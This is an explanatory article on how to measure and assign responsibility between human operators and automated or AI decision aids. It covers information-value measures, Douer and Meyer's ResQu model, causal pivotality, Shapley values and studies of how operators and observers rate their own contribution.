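An operator can have information about an item and still have no reason to change what happens to it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure the payoff that information could add. If R is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows the signals in brackets, then the value of human judgements beyond the AI's predictions is

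R(AI, human) − R(AI).

This sets an upper limit on what people's judgements could contribute, since real decision-makers won't combine the two sources perfectly. It also depends on the payoffs, unlike the test for private information.

An inspector's decisions can contain information about cracks and still be worth 0 points, as they are for the inspector with the students' average cutoffs. A flagged casting that this inspector passes still has a 50% chance of being cracked, and an unflagged casting that the inspector rejects has a 31% chance. With the factory's payoffs, it's best to reject any casting whose chance of being cracked is above 40%, so an ideal decision-maker who knew both the flag and the inspector's decision would follow the flag every time. An inspector with the same hearing and the best cutoffs overrides the program so seldom that the decisions contain less information, about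 0.01 bits, yet they add 7 points per 1,000 castings.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, define "boundary regret" as how much one would lose in a single case by keeping the action that was best on the model's evidence after learning what the human knows. It is zero unless the human's information moves the probability across the threshold between two actions. Suppose an inspector hears a dull note that raises the probability of a crack in a casting from 10% to 30%. If the threshold for rejecting the casting is 40%, the inspector should pass it with or without the note. If the threshold is about 5%, as for brake castings, the inspector should reject it either way. With a threshold of 20%, the note would change the decision from passing to rejecting. Shah and colleagues prove that boundary regret, averaged over everything the human might report, equals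 the value of consulting the human.

Independent information is therefore valuable only if it can change the operator's choice of action. If no possible observation could move the probability across the threshold, a rational operator would always choose the action the model's evidence favours. Their optimal share of responsibility under the general ResQu formula would then be 0, however much they knew.

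Shah and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays, with five radiologists, one AI model and five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. They estimated how much each radiologist's judgement improved the model's predictions and how useful it was for decisions. They then changed the payoffs while keeping the images and judgements the same.

When a false alarm and a miss were equally bad, the threshold was 50%, and information and decision value tended to be positively correlated across images, with an average rank correlation of 0.48 over the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, the threshold rose to 83%, and few of the model's probabilities were near it. In 18 of the 25 combinations, the radiologist's judgement then had no estimated decision value for any image. Even among the tenth of images on which the radiologist and the model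 disagreed most, 97% had an estimated value of zero, compared with 11% when the errors were equally bad.

The distinction is useful in practice when a hospital can have people review only some cases. When errors were equally bad and a radiologist reviewed a tenth of the images, choosing those images by estimated decision value produced 8.8 more correct decisions per 100 images than the model alone. Choosing the images where the radiologist was expected to improve the prediction most produced 4.6, hardly better than the 3.9 from choosing at random. The simple rule of sending the radiologist the images closest to the model's threshold produced 7.4. With the threshold at 83%, no practical method produced much benefit.

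These gains are weak evidence of how much radiologists would add to the best current systems. When radiologists reviewed half the images, the number of correct decisions rose by 33 per 100, so the model alone must have been wrong about at least a third of them. The model used an image-recognition design from 2017. In addition, the answer counted as correct for each image was the majority vote of the other four radiologists, so a radiologist could be marked correct for a mistake that colleagues also tend to make.

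### What happens when people and AI decide together

All these methods estimate what human judgement could add if it were combined well with the AI's, but combining them well is difficult. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The people may still have had something to add, because a team can also fall short by making poor use of what its members know.

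In the model Amin and colleagues use, a person who perfectly combined the AI's advice with their own information would never do worse with AI than without it, so any loss must come from how people use the advice.

For example, people made poor use of an AI's predictions when detecting deepfakes, which are videos altered with AI to show things that didn't happen. Guo and colleagues estimated that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value that an ideal decision-maker could get from all the available information. The AI's help raised the share in people's decisions from about 15% to about 30%, but their final decisions still lacked over half of the value in its predictions.

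The 15% and the 65% shouldn't be added together, because the information behind them may overlap. People's judgements could add anything from nothing, if people noticed only what the AI also detected, to close to the full 15%, if they noticed different things. Finding out how much they add requires measuring the value of the judgements and the AI's predictions together. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which describes an earlier version of this approach, notes that the approach measures the improvement an ideal decision-maker could achieve, so the figures don't predict what people will do with better information.

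Guo and colleagues then ran an online experiment to help people find information they were missing. People gained more from an AI model when its predictions contained more information that their own judgements lacked. They gained still more when an explanation highlighted the features of a case that gave the prediction this extra information. A standard explanation, which showed only how each feature had affected the prediction, helped less. A designer can therefore improve a human-AI team by choosing a model for the information it adds to its users' judgements, even if another model is more accurate alone.

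Some teams of people and AI now do better than either alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided how much stock to order. A conventional algorithm's recommendation went directly to a person, to a large language model, or to the model first and then to a person who made the final decision. Demand and deliveries were the same in all three conditions. Averaged over three scenarios, people who decided after the language model scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the better of the other two arrangements, which scored 0.484.

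This is direct evidence that people can improve on a language model's decisions, since the human step was the only difference between the team and the model working with the algorithm. But the experiment measured results, so it doesn't show whether people had information the model lacked or made better choices with the same information. According to *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), earlier researchers urged others to identify the specific source of any expected gain. The sources they list include different information and different objectives, which roughly match Douer and Meyer's two examples, as well as different models of the world and different kinds of output. To find the source of the gain in the inventory task, researchers could give the language model everything the participants saw and check whether the gain disappeared.

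### Forecasters in 2026

Forecasting is a good place to look for human contributions because the outcomes are public and both people and AI systems make numerical forecasts. By 2026 the two were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, on the same questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The gap was small in spring 2026 and again in a separate summer comparison, which covered questions from May to August. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer, a statistical tie.

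These comparisons measure average performance, not information or choice of action, so when people and AI systems tie, people may add a good deal or almost nothing. By the formula for correlated detectors, two equally sensitive detectors can together be 15% more sensitive than either alone if their observations have a correlation of 0.5, but less than 3% more sensitive if the correlation is 0.9. The positive correlation that Byun and Wilder found between the errors of people and language models therefore matters more for the human contribution than which performs better on average.

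A market price is a more demanding comparison because it already combines many traders' judgements. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current price before they answer. In a forecasting forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked which of these forecasters improved on the price. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, although an entry called Cassi-2026-05-10 and the median of the superforecasters came close.

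Failing to beat the price is some evidence that a forecaster has little to add, but it doesn't rule out private information. The emergency physicians were less accurate than a simple score but still knew something the score didn't include. A forecaster might adjust the price in the right direction but by too much, and so be less accurate than the price. The test for private information is whether the forecaster's departures from the price help to predict the outcome once the price is known. If they do, someone else could improve on the price by moving it part of the way towards the forecast.

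### People in lending and software

Evidence from workplaces often covers whether people take part rather than what they contribute, because taking part is easier to record. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied what people do in partly automated decisions about consumer loans. They proposed adding the handling of special cases to the human roles that earlier researchers had described. Someone in this role could well have independent information, for instance about an applicant whose circumstances don't fit the standard form. But identifying the role doesn't establish that the person's decisions are better than the system's. To test that, a lender could check whether the employee's judgement predicts who repays among applicants its credit model doesn't distinguish. The test would work only if the lender also knew whether similar applicants whom the employee turned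 down would have repaid, which it can't observe because they received no loan.

The Decoder reports that AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that people remained involved even though AI was automating some components of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

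The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, emphasized AI's contribution instead. In an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements needn't conflict, because AI can be a major factor while people still contribute to most changes. Neither includes an estimate of how much worse the work would be without the people.

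The 88% measures involvement. Converting it into a human share of causal responsibility would require knowing how well the final code can be predicted from the AI's proposals. The figure also doesn't distinguish information from choice of action. A developer who knows that customers need a different feature contributes information the AI lacks. Another developer may have the same information as the AI but judge better whether a faster program is worth a greater risk of failure. A third may rename a few variables in code that already worked. All three would presumably count towards the 88%. To find out what they contributed, Google could keep the version the AI would have submitted without them and compare how often each version failed or needed repair, and how well it did what users wanted.

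## Judging a single past decision

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS reported losses of more than $2 billion from one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023) use this case to ask whether people should always have to resign if they ignore an automated warning and something then goes wrong.

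Anti-fraud systems give many false alarms, so ignoring a warning can be a sensible decision even if it turns out badly. To judge the managers' decision, an investigator would need to know how strong this warning was and what information the managers had that the system lacked.

### Why an average share can't settle one case

One casting isn't enough to estimate the probabilities needed to calculate an entropy. An investigator could take them from the factory's records, but the resulting share would describe the recorded castings as a group. In the worked case, for example, the inspector has a 12% share but doesn't make 12% of the decision on any one casting. The inspector follows the program on 984 castings in 1,000 and overrides it on 16.

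Applying the formula to an individual casting doesn't work either. Entropy is the average of −log₂ p over everything that might happen, so the version for one event would be

log₂ P(action | recommendation) / log₂ P(action).

This ratio is about 0.02 if the inspector rejects a flagged casting. It is about 7 if the inspector passes one, because that happens so rarely. The ratio measures how surprising the action was. It can't be anyone's share in the action, because it can exceed 1.

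Douer and Meyer regard the human contribution as zero in events where the automation alone determined the outcome, as when a car brakes by itself in an emergency. For events in which the operator chose the action, they devised one measure of the operator's part in forming the belief behind the decision and another of how reasonable the action was.

### The operator's part in forming the belief

Suppose an investigator can reconstruct what the operator observed. Bayes' rule then gives three estimates of how likely each possible situation was. Estimate A uses only the automation's information, estimate O uses only the operator's own observation, and estimate C combines the two. Douer and Meyer define the operator's share in the information as

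D(C, A) / [D(C, A) + D(C, O)].

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are. To calculate it, one averages the two distributions, subtracts the mean of their entropies from the entropy of this average, and takes the square root. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The operator's information share is therefore large if their observation moves the combined estimate far from the estimate based on the automation alone. The share is 0 if the operator's observation doesn't change the estimate, and 1 if the automation's information doesn't change it.

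Douer and Meyer's example is about signals and noise in general, but its numbers can be applied to the factory. One casting in five is cracked. The program has a d′ of 2.0 and flags 69% of the cracked castings and 7% of the sound ones, while the inspector has a d′ of 1.5. A correct decision is worth 10 points, scrapping a sound casting is worth −10, and passing a cracked one is worth −20. The paper gives this last payoff as 20 in one place, but its calculations use −20, and a payoff of 20 would make passing every casting the best policy.

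The program flags a casting as cracked (a "signal"). The inspector hears a note 1.5 standard deviations clearer than the average for uncracked castings, which is strong evidence that this one is uncracked ("noise"), and passes it. The casting turns out to be cracked.

| Evidence | Probability that the casting is cracked |
|---|---|
| Program's flag only | 0.72 |
| Inspector's note only | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.08 |

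A note this clear is about 29 times as likely to come from a sound casting as from a cracked one, which outweighs the flag. The combined estimate differs from the program's by 0.58 and from the inspector's by 0.16, so the inspector's information share is 0.58/(0.58 + 0.16), or about 79%. The inspector provided most of the information even though the program is more sensitive. The formula for the average human share gives only about 42% for an inspector who makes the best use of this program.

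The information share in a single decision can also be lower than the average share. If an inspector with a d′ of 3 hears a note exactly halfway between the averages for sound and cracked castings, the note is equally likely to come from either kind, so it leaves the program's estimate unchanged and the inspector's information share is 0. For an inspector with a d′ of 1.5, the same reading, 1.5 standard deviations duller than the average for sound castings, is the average for cracked castings, so that inspector should take it as evidence of a crack. Douer and Meyer point out that, for a fixed reading, the strength of the operator's evidence rises with sensitivity up to a point and then falls.

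The 79% is less precise than it looks because it depends on how common cracks are. With the same flag and the same note, the inspector's share would be about 67% if half the castings were cracked instead of a fifth, and about 51% if four-fifths were. Estimates A and O both start from the proportion of cracked castings, and the formula in effect credits that information to whichever party's evidence agrees with it. When cracks are rare, the credit goes to the inspector, because the note suggests there is no crack.

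An alternative is to compare how far each piece of evidence shifts the logarithm of the odds, since shifts from independent evidence add up. The flag multiplies the odds of a crack by about 10 and the note divides them by about 29, so the inspector's share of the total shift is 59%, however common cracks are.

Douer and Meyer also warn that when both distances are close to zero, the ratio compares two small effects. They recommend reporting the distances along with the share.

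The information share assumes that the operator combined the evidence correctly. An inspector who heard the clear note, ignored it and scrapped the casting because of the flag would still be assigned a 79% share. The share therefore measures how much the operator's evidence should have contributed to the belief. Calculating it requires a record of that evidence. A microphone could supply one in the factory, but no instrument records a doctor's impression of a patient.

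### Whether the action was reasonable

Since investigators can usually see what an operator did but not what they believed, Douer and Meyer's other measure starts from the action. They calculate the expected payoff, U, of each available action from the combined estimate, and convert it into a probability with the softmax function:

P(action) = e^U / (sum of e^U over all the actions).

The reasonableness of an action is its probability divided by the probability of the best action. This simplifies to e^(−L), where L is the expected loss from choosing that action instead of the best one. Douer and Meyer chose a gradual measure because under a strict rule, an action only very slightly worse than the best would count as wrong.

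In the example, passing the casting has an expected payoff of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20, or 7.6 points. Scrapping it, which Douer and Meyer call accepting the signal, has an expected payoff of 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10, or −8.4 points. Passing it was therefore fully reasonable, with a score of 1, even though the casting was cracked. About 8% of castings with the same flag and the same note are cracked, and an inspector who passes all of them makes the best decision each time.

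The inspector's evidence also changed the best decision from scrapping the casting to keeping it. With these payoffs, the inspector should scrap any casting that is more than 40% likely to be cracked. The probability of a crack was 72% given the flag alone, but 8% given both the flag and the note.

Scrapping the casting would have had a reasonableness of e^(−16), or about 0.0000001. But if we divide all the payoffs by ten, the expected loss falls from 16 to 1.6 and the reasonableness of scrapping rises to about 0.2. The threshold is still 40%, so the best action at every probability is the same as before. If the payoffs were sums of money, scrapping the casting would look far more reasonable in pounds than in pence.

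Douer and Meyer report that reasonableness is close to 0 or 1 in most of the situations they examined, and attribute this to the exponential function. The size of their payoffs matters just as much. With the original payoffs, the worse action has a reasonableness above 0.1 only if the probability of a crack is within about five percentage points of the threshold. With payoffs a tenth as large, its reasonableness is above 0.1 whenever the probability of a crack is below about 86%.

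Researchers who fit the softmax function to people's choices normally estimate a scale for the payoffs from how consistently people choose the better option. Douer and Meyer's formula has no such scale, so its result depends on the units of the payoffs. An investigator could instead divide the expected loss from an action by the loss if the action were certain to be wrong. Scrapping a casting that is certainly sound loses 20 points, and scrapping this one had an expected loss of 16 points, so it would have been 80% as bad, whatever the units.

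Even with a sensible scale, the measure scores the action, not the reasoning behind it. An inspector who was in a hurry to finish the shift and passed the casting without listening would also score 1. The calculation also uses the operator's own payoffs, so an inspector who didn't care whether brakes failed could score 1 for passing every casting. An employer or a court would want to substitute the payoffs the inspector should have used.

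### Pivotal actions

Computer scientists who study causation take another approach to single events and ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* begins with an election between two candidates. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, any one of the winner's six voters could have changed the result by switching. If the vote is 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, but if five of them had switched, each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive, or "pivotal".

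Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility as

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that person's action pivotal. Each of the winner's supporters has a degree of 1 after a 6–5 vote and 1/6 after an 11–0 vote. Anyone whose action did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, explain why the extra changes are necessary. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. By the usual legal test, an action causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Neither shooter meets this test, which implies that nobody caused the death. In Chockler and Halpern's definition, each shooter becomes pivotal if we imagine that the other didn't fire, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

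These degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total. The six voters in the close election each have a degree of 1, for a total of 6. A high degree for the operator therefore doesn't imply a low one for the automation.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected from what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient may have a degree of responsibility of 1 but deserve little blame if the doctor could not have known that the drug was dangerous for that patient. Chockler and Halpern add that, in legal arguments, what the doctor should have known may matter more than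 what the doctor did know.

### Actions that depend on earlier actions

Unlike voters who act independently, an operator usually acts after seeing the automation's recommendation. If we imagine a different recommendation, we also have to assume something about how the operator would have responded. Structural causal models, which represent each event as a function of the events that influence it, make these assumptions explicit.

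*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows how the assumptions can lead to a wrong judgment. In its example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this, poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Halpern and Judea Pearl's widely used definition of causation lets us hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed while imagining that the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine. The victim would then have lived, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

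In another of their examples, an assassin poisons the victim's water early in the evening and would have poisoned it later if it had still been safe. To save the victim, we have to change what the assassin does at both times. The simple legal test therefore counts the assassin's decision not to add poison later as part of the cause, even though the assassin decided this only because the water was already poisoned.

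Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an action can be part of a cause only if the person would have had the same information at that point in the imagined alternative. They also require that the cause, together with any other changes we have to imagine, include nothing unnecessary. Under these conditions, the early poisoning is the only cause in one story, and the poisoning of the wine is the only cause in the other.

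Triantafyllou and colleagues also change how responsibility depends on these causes, so that an agent can't reduce its own degree of responsibility by being ready to make further mistakes. If an inspector scraps a sound casting at the first check but would otherwise have scrapped it at a second, the second mistake shouldn't make the inspector less responsible for the first. When they simulated a card game and corrected for the problems they had identified, the players' degrees of responsibility changed by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the method, so the choice of definition can matter as much as the facts of the case.

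Schölkopf and Jin use structural causal models to assign responsibility in systems where an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. They hold the person responsible for a bad outcome only if the AI referred the case and the person would have made the same mistake without the AI. Otherwise, they hold the AI and whoever designed its rule for referring cases responsible.

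The last of these rules assigns responsibility for a failure that did not affect the outcome. Schölkopf and Jin accept that this may seem counterintuitive, but they want to hold AI systems to the standard of always considering whether to ask for help. Their rules therefore combine judgements about causes and duties, which the ResQu model keeps separate.

### Dividing the responsibility

If the parties' responsibility has to add up to a fixed total, investigators can use the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. To calculate it, they add the parties one at a time, record how much each one changes the probability of the outcome, and average each party's changes over every possible order. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members, and shows that it is the only division with certain desirable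 properties.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to an example in which two automated vehicles approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have given the first vehicle an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. If either had stopped, they would not have crashed.

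For each group of vehicles, Mu and Najib keep that group's actions as they were and assume that everyone else does their best to prevent the crash:

| Vehicles that still don't brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first vehicle's failure to brake raises the probability of a crash by 0.48 if the second vehicle brakes and by 0.8 if it doesn't. The average, 0.64, is the first vehicle's responsibility. The same calculation gives the second vehicle 0.24. Neither is responsible for the remaining 0.12, because the crash could have happened even if both had braked. The first vehicle has a larger share because it was better able to stop. A more capable operator also has a larger share in the ResQu model, but that is because their actions depend less on the automation.

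Shapley values and pivotality can differ considerably when there are several machines. Suppose two cameras both flag a sound casting, and the inspector scraps anything that at least one of them flags. The inspector is pivotal, with a degree of 1. Each camera has a degree of 1/2, since its flag would have been decisive if the other camera hadn't flagged the casting. If scrapping the casting required the inspector and at least one flag, the Shapley value would be 2/3 for the inspector and 1/6 for each camera. According to *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), Chockler and Halpern's degree is meant to be comparable between situations, while a Shapley-type value compares the participants within one situation.

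Schölkopf and Jin object that a Shapley value can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task, which may not match people's intuitions about collaboration. For example, an inspector who checks most of the castings will tend to be involved in most of the mistakes, even with the lowest error rate per casting.

### Taking away someone's options

In traffic, people and machines can influence one another by getting in the way. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) measure this influence in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* as the fraction of another agent's safe moves that an action removes, compared with the default move everyone expects.

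In one of their examples, two agents share a narrow lane and the default is to stay still. If the first agent stays still, the second has six safe moves. If the first moves one step towards the second, only five are left, so the first agent's responsibility for the second's situation is 1/6. If the rules of the lane instead required everyone to move one step in that direction, the same move would be the default and would score 0. The measure thus includes a judgement about what people ought to do. George and colleagues later adapted it to continuous movement, since real vehicles don't move in whole steps.

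The original measure has the same difficulty as the simple legal test when several agents block the same moves. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot crossing the path of some pedestrians. The robot and one pedestrian both block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If either had stayed still, the other would still have blocked those moves, so each scores 0. The revised method captures their joint effect by calculating the reduction for the pair together. It also ranks agents by their influence. An agent that restricts someone on its own can share the top rank with agents that do so only jointly. Agents whose effect depends on the actions of higher-ranked agents are placed lower.

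For a human operator, this kind of measure is most useful when the automation limits what the operator can do. Automation does this when it locks the controls or gives a warning too late for anyone to respond, but not when it gives bad advice in good time, however persuasive the advice is.

### One false alarm by several measures

The disagreement between these measures is easiest to see when an operator with the final say approves a false alarm. In the earlier worked case with the accurate program, the inspector has a d′ of 1 and the average human share is 12%, calculated from Douer and Meyer's figures. Suppose the program flags a sound casting, and the inspector hears a note that is exactly average for a sound casting. At this sensitivity, the note is only weak evidence that the casting is sound. Given both the flag and the note, the casting is 74% likely to be cracked, so the inspector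 follows the program and scraps it.

| Measure | Inspector | Program | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human share | 12% | – | How much uncertainty about the inspector's actions remains, over many castings, once the flags are known? |
| Information share | 18% | 82% | Whose evidence did more to shape the best estimate for this casting? |
| Reasonableness | 1 | – | Was scrapping it the best choice on that estimate? |
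| Pivotality, 1/(N+1) | 1 | 1 | Could a different action by this party have saved the casting? |
| Chockler and Halpern's blame | 0.26 | – | How likely was it, on the evidence, that the inspector would be scrapping a sound casting? |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | How should the two divide responsibility for the outcome? |
| Action-space reduction | – | 0 | Did the program take away any of the inspector's options? |

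The inspector is fully responsible by pivotality because a veto would have saved the casting. The program is also fully responsible, because without its flag the inspector would have passed a casting with this note. The 12% and the 1 don't contradict each other, because the 12% describes how closely the inspector's actions follow the program's over many castings, and the 1 what the inspector could have done about this one.

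The Shapley value depends on how we describe the inspector's part. The inspector's rule was to scrap a casting like this only if the program flagged it. If we keep that rule fixed, either party could have prevented the outcome, so each gets 1/2. If we keep fixed only the act of scrapping, a different recommendation would have changed nothing, so the inspector gets 1 and the program 0. Triantafyllou and colleagues raised this problem about the assassin. It arises here because the inspector acted on information that would have been different without the flag.

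Schölkopf and Jin's rules instead hold the AI and the designer of its rule for referring cases responsible, because an inspector working without the program would have passed this casting, so the mistake was avoidable. But the rules assign responsibility this way because the AI could have asked a person for help, and here a person was already making the decision. The program did harm by misleading the inspector, which their categories don't describe.

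Pivotality is the most serious challenge to Douer and Meyer's claim that operators have significant responsibility only when they make a unique contribution. An operator in an isolated room who presses a button whenever a light comes on adds no information, so the ResQu model assigns them a share of 0. Yet if the operator was free not to press the button, each press was pivotal and had a degree of responsibility of 1.

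Being able to prevent one bad outcome doesn't mean being able to prevent bad outcomes in general, which weakens the challenge. An inspector without a hammer could have saved this casting with a veto, but had no evidence to justify one because they couldn't tell which flagged castings were sound. For every 1,000 castings, vetoing every flag would save 75 sound ones but let 350 cracked ones through.

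This is why several writers require more than causation before they hold someone morally responsible. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) describes three usual conditions: the agent controlled the action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that they could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. In Beckers's version of the last condition, agents should minimise the probability of the outcome and, where possible, the probability of causing it. The inspector who scraps the sound casting did neither, since passing it would have ruled out scrapping a sound one, and is therefore responsible for the loss by this definition. But Beckers treats blame as a further question that depends on how good the alternatives were, and passing the casting would have meant a 74% chance of shipping a cracked one.

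Pivotality is also the same for this inspector and a careless one. Suppose the note had been two standard deviations clearer than the average for sound castings, and the inspector had scrapped the casting anyway. The probability of a crack would have been 28%, below the 40% threshold. The inspector's information share would rise from 18% to 64%, the reasonableness of scrapping would fall from 1 to 0.54, and the degree of blame would rise from 0.26 to 0.72. Pivotality would still be 1, because a veto was available in both cases.

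A UBS manager with the authority to act on the warning could have been pivotal if doing so would have stopped the trading in time. To say more, an investigator would need the system's hit and false-alarm rates, the managers' own ability to detect fraud, and the cost of each kind of mistake. Douer and Meyer explain how to use these figures but don't supply them for UBS, so they leave open whether the resignations were justified.

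## How operators and observers judge responsibility

People who judge an operator rarely know the hit rates, the payoffs or what the operator noticed, so they rely on impressions, as operators do when they judge themselves. In a few cases, researchers have compared these impressions with what the operator actually contributed.

### Rating one's own contribution

In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, the students who sorted rectangles answered questions after working with each program. They reported whether they had used the program's indications, whether they had relied on these more than on their own ability, and whether they could have done as well without the program. Douer and Meyer averaged the answers to these three questions on a scale from 1 to 7, with a high rating meaning that the student reported a large contribution of their own. They also asked the students whether a person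 using the program "remains responsible for the classification process".

| Students' d′ | Program's d′ | Measured share | Rating of own contribution | Rating of another person's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 77% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 46% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 85% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 60% | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The students' ratings of their own contribution had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured shares across the four conditions, so students could tell roughly in which conditions they contributed more. But no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to a share of 46%, so the ratings don't show whether students overestimated their share.

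Douer and Meyer also used mediation analysis to examine what the ratings were based on. This method divides the statistical effect of one variable on another into parts that run through other variables. About 36% of the effect of the optimal share on students' ratings ran through how good they thought the program was, about 20% through the measured share, and 15% through how good they thought they were themselves. These estimates are uncertain enough that their order could be different. If the order is right, an operator whose program seems better than it is will tend to underrate their own part in the results.

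Douer and Meyer conclude that students rated another person's responsibility much like their own, but they rescaled both sets of ratings before comparing them, which hides any difference in overall level. Before rescaling, students rated their own contribution 3.9 on average and the other person's responsibility 5.3. The wording could explain this gap. Only the item about another person used the word "responsible", and a student can believe that the program contributed most to the result but that the human is still accountable for it.

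### Doing the task and watching it

Observers can easily see what an operator does but may overlook how the situation limits the operator. In psychology, the "fundamental attribution error" is the tendency to explain other people's behaviour too much by their character or ability and too little by their circumstances.

Douer and Meyer tested 30 pairs of engineering students for this error. One student in each pair, the actor, sorted rectangles with the help of an alert. The other, the observer, sat behind the actor and could see the rectangles, alerts, decisions and results. The task and the two levels of alert accuracy were the same as for the less accurate students in the first experiment. Actors and observers then answered the same questions about the actor in separate parts of the laboratory.

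| | Less accurate alert | Accurate alert |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal share | 69% | 12% |
| Measured share | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating of their contribution | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the actors' contribution | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Both groups recognised that the actor contributed less with the accurate alert, and their ratings did not differ significantly on average. But the observers saw a smaller difference between the two alerts. When asked which alert the actor had relied on more, actors averaged 6.2 and observers 5.0 on a scale where 4 means no difference and 7 means far more reliance on the accurate alert.

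Douer and Meyer conclude that observers took too little account of how good the alerts were. But the observers may have had a good reason for their answers. Judging by their average hit and false-alarm rates, the actors overrode the accurate alert on about 15% of items, whereas an optimal operator would override it on fewer than 2%. An observer who saw those overrides could reasonably think the actor was contributing a good deal.

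Actors and observers also differed about the less accurate alert, which was exactly as sensitive as the actor. Actors rated their own ability at 4.3 and the alert's at about 3.7. Observers rated the actor's ability at 4.4, and rated the alert's at 5.0 if they saw it before the more accurate one and 3.6 if they saw it after. Douer and Meyer suggest that actors treated the alert's errors as typical of it but didn't judge their own errors the same way.

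### A false alert in a dairy

Douer and Meyer suspect that a manager, who sees less of the work than these observers did, might be more biased. Their evidence comes from the control room of a dairy in Israel, where the operator should always have followed the alerts and so had an optimal share of responsibility of 0. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) give the figures in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*.

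Each of the dairy's 30 milk tanks has a sensor that signals when the tank is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and signals that a tank is empty when it still has milk in it. Flushing that tank ruins the milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. An operator who doubts an alert can climb up to the tank and look inside, but if the tank is empty, the 15-minute delay costs 750 shekels.

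Operators estimated that their memory of whether a tank contained milk was right nine times out of ten. But only about one alert in 3,900 is false, so even when the operator believes that the tank still contains milk, the probability that it does is only about 0.2%. Flushing the tank then costs about 11 shekels on average and checking it about 748, so following the alert is cheaper.

Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five people at the dairy: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer. In the first incident, the operator followed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The supervisor in the story had filled the tank half an hour earlier but was away from the control room. The control-room operator who was interviewed thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and had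 little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor who was interviewed held the operator in the story fully responsible, and the other three gave similar ratings.

In the second incident, the operator ruined only 400 litres, and the alert was more plausible because the tank had last been filled some hours earlier. The supervisor and the two managers now held the operator only partly responsible, while the production worker's rating didn't change. In the third, the operator doubted a true alert and went to check the tank. This was the wrong choice according to the calculation, but most of the five thought the operator had acted correctly. Three of them still held the operator responsible for the delay.

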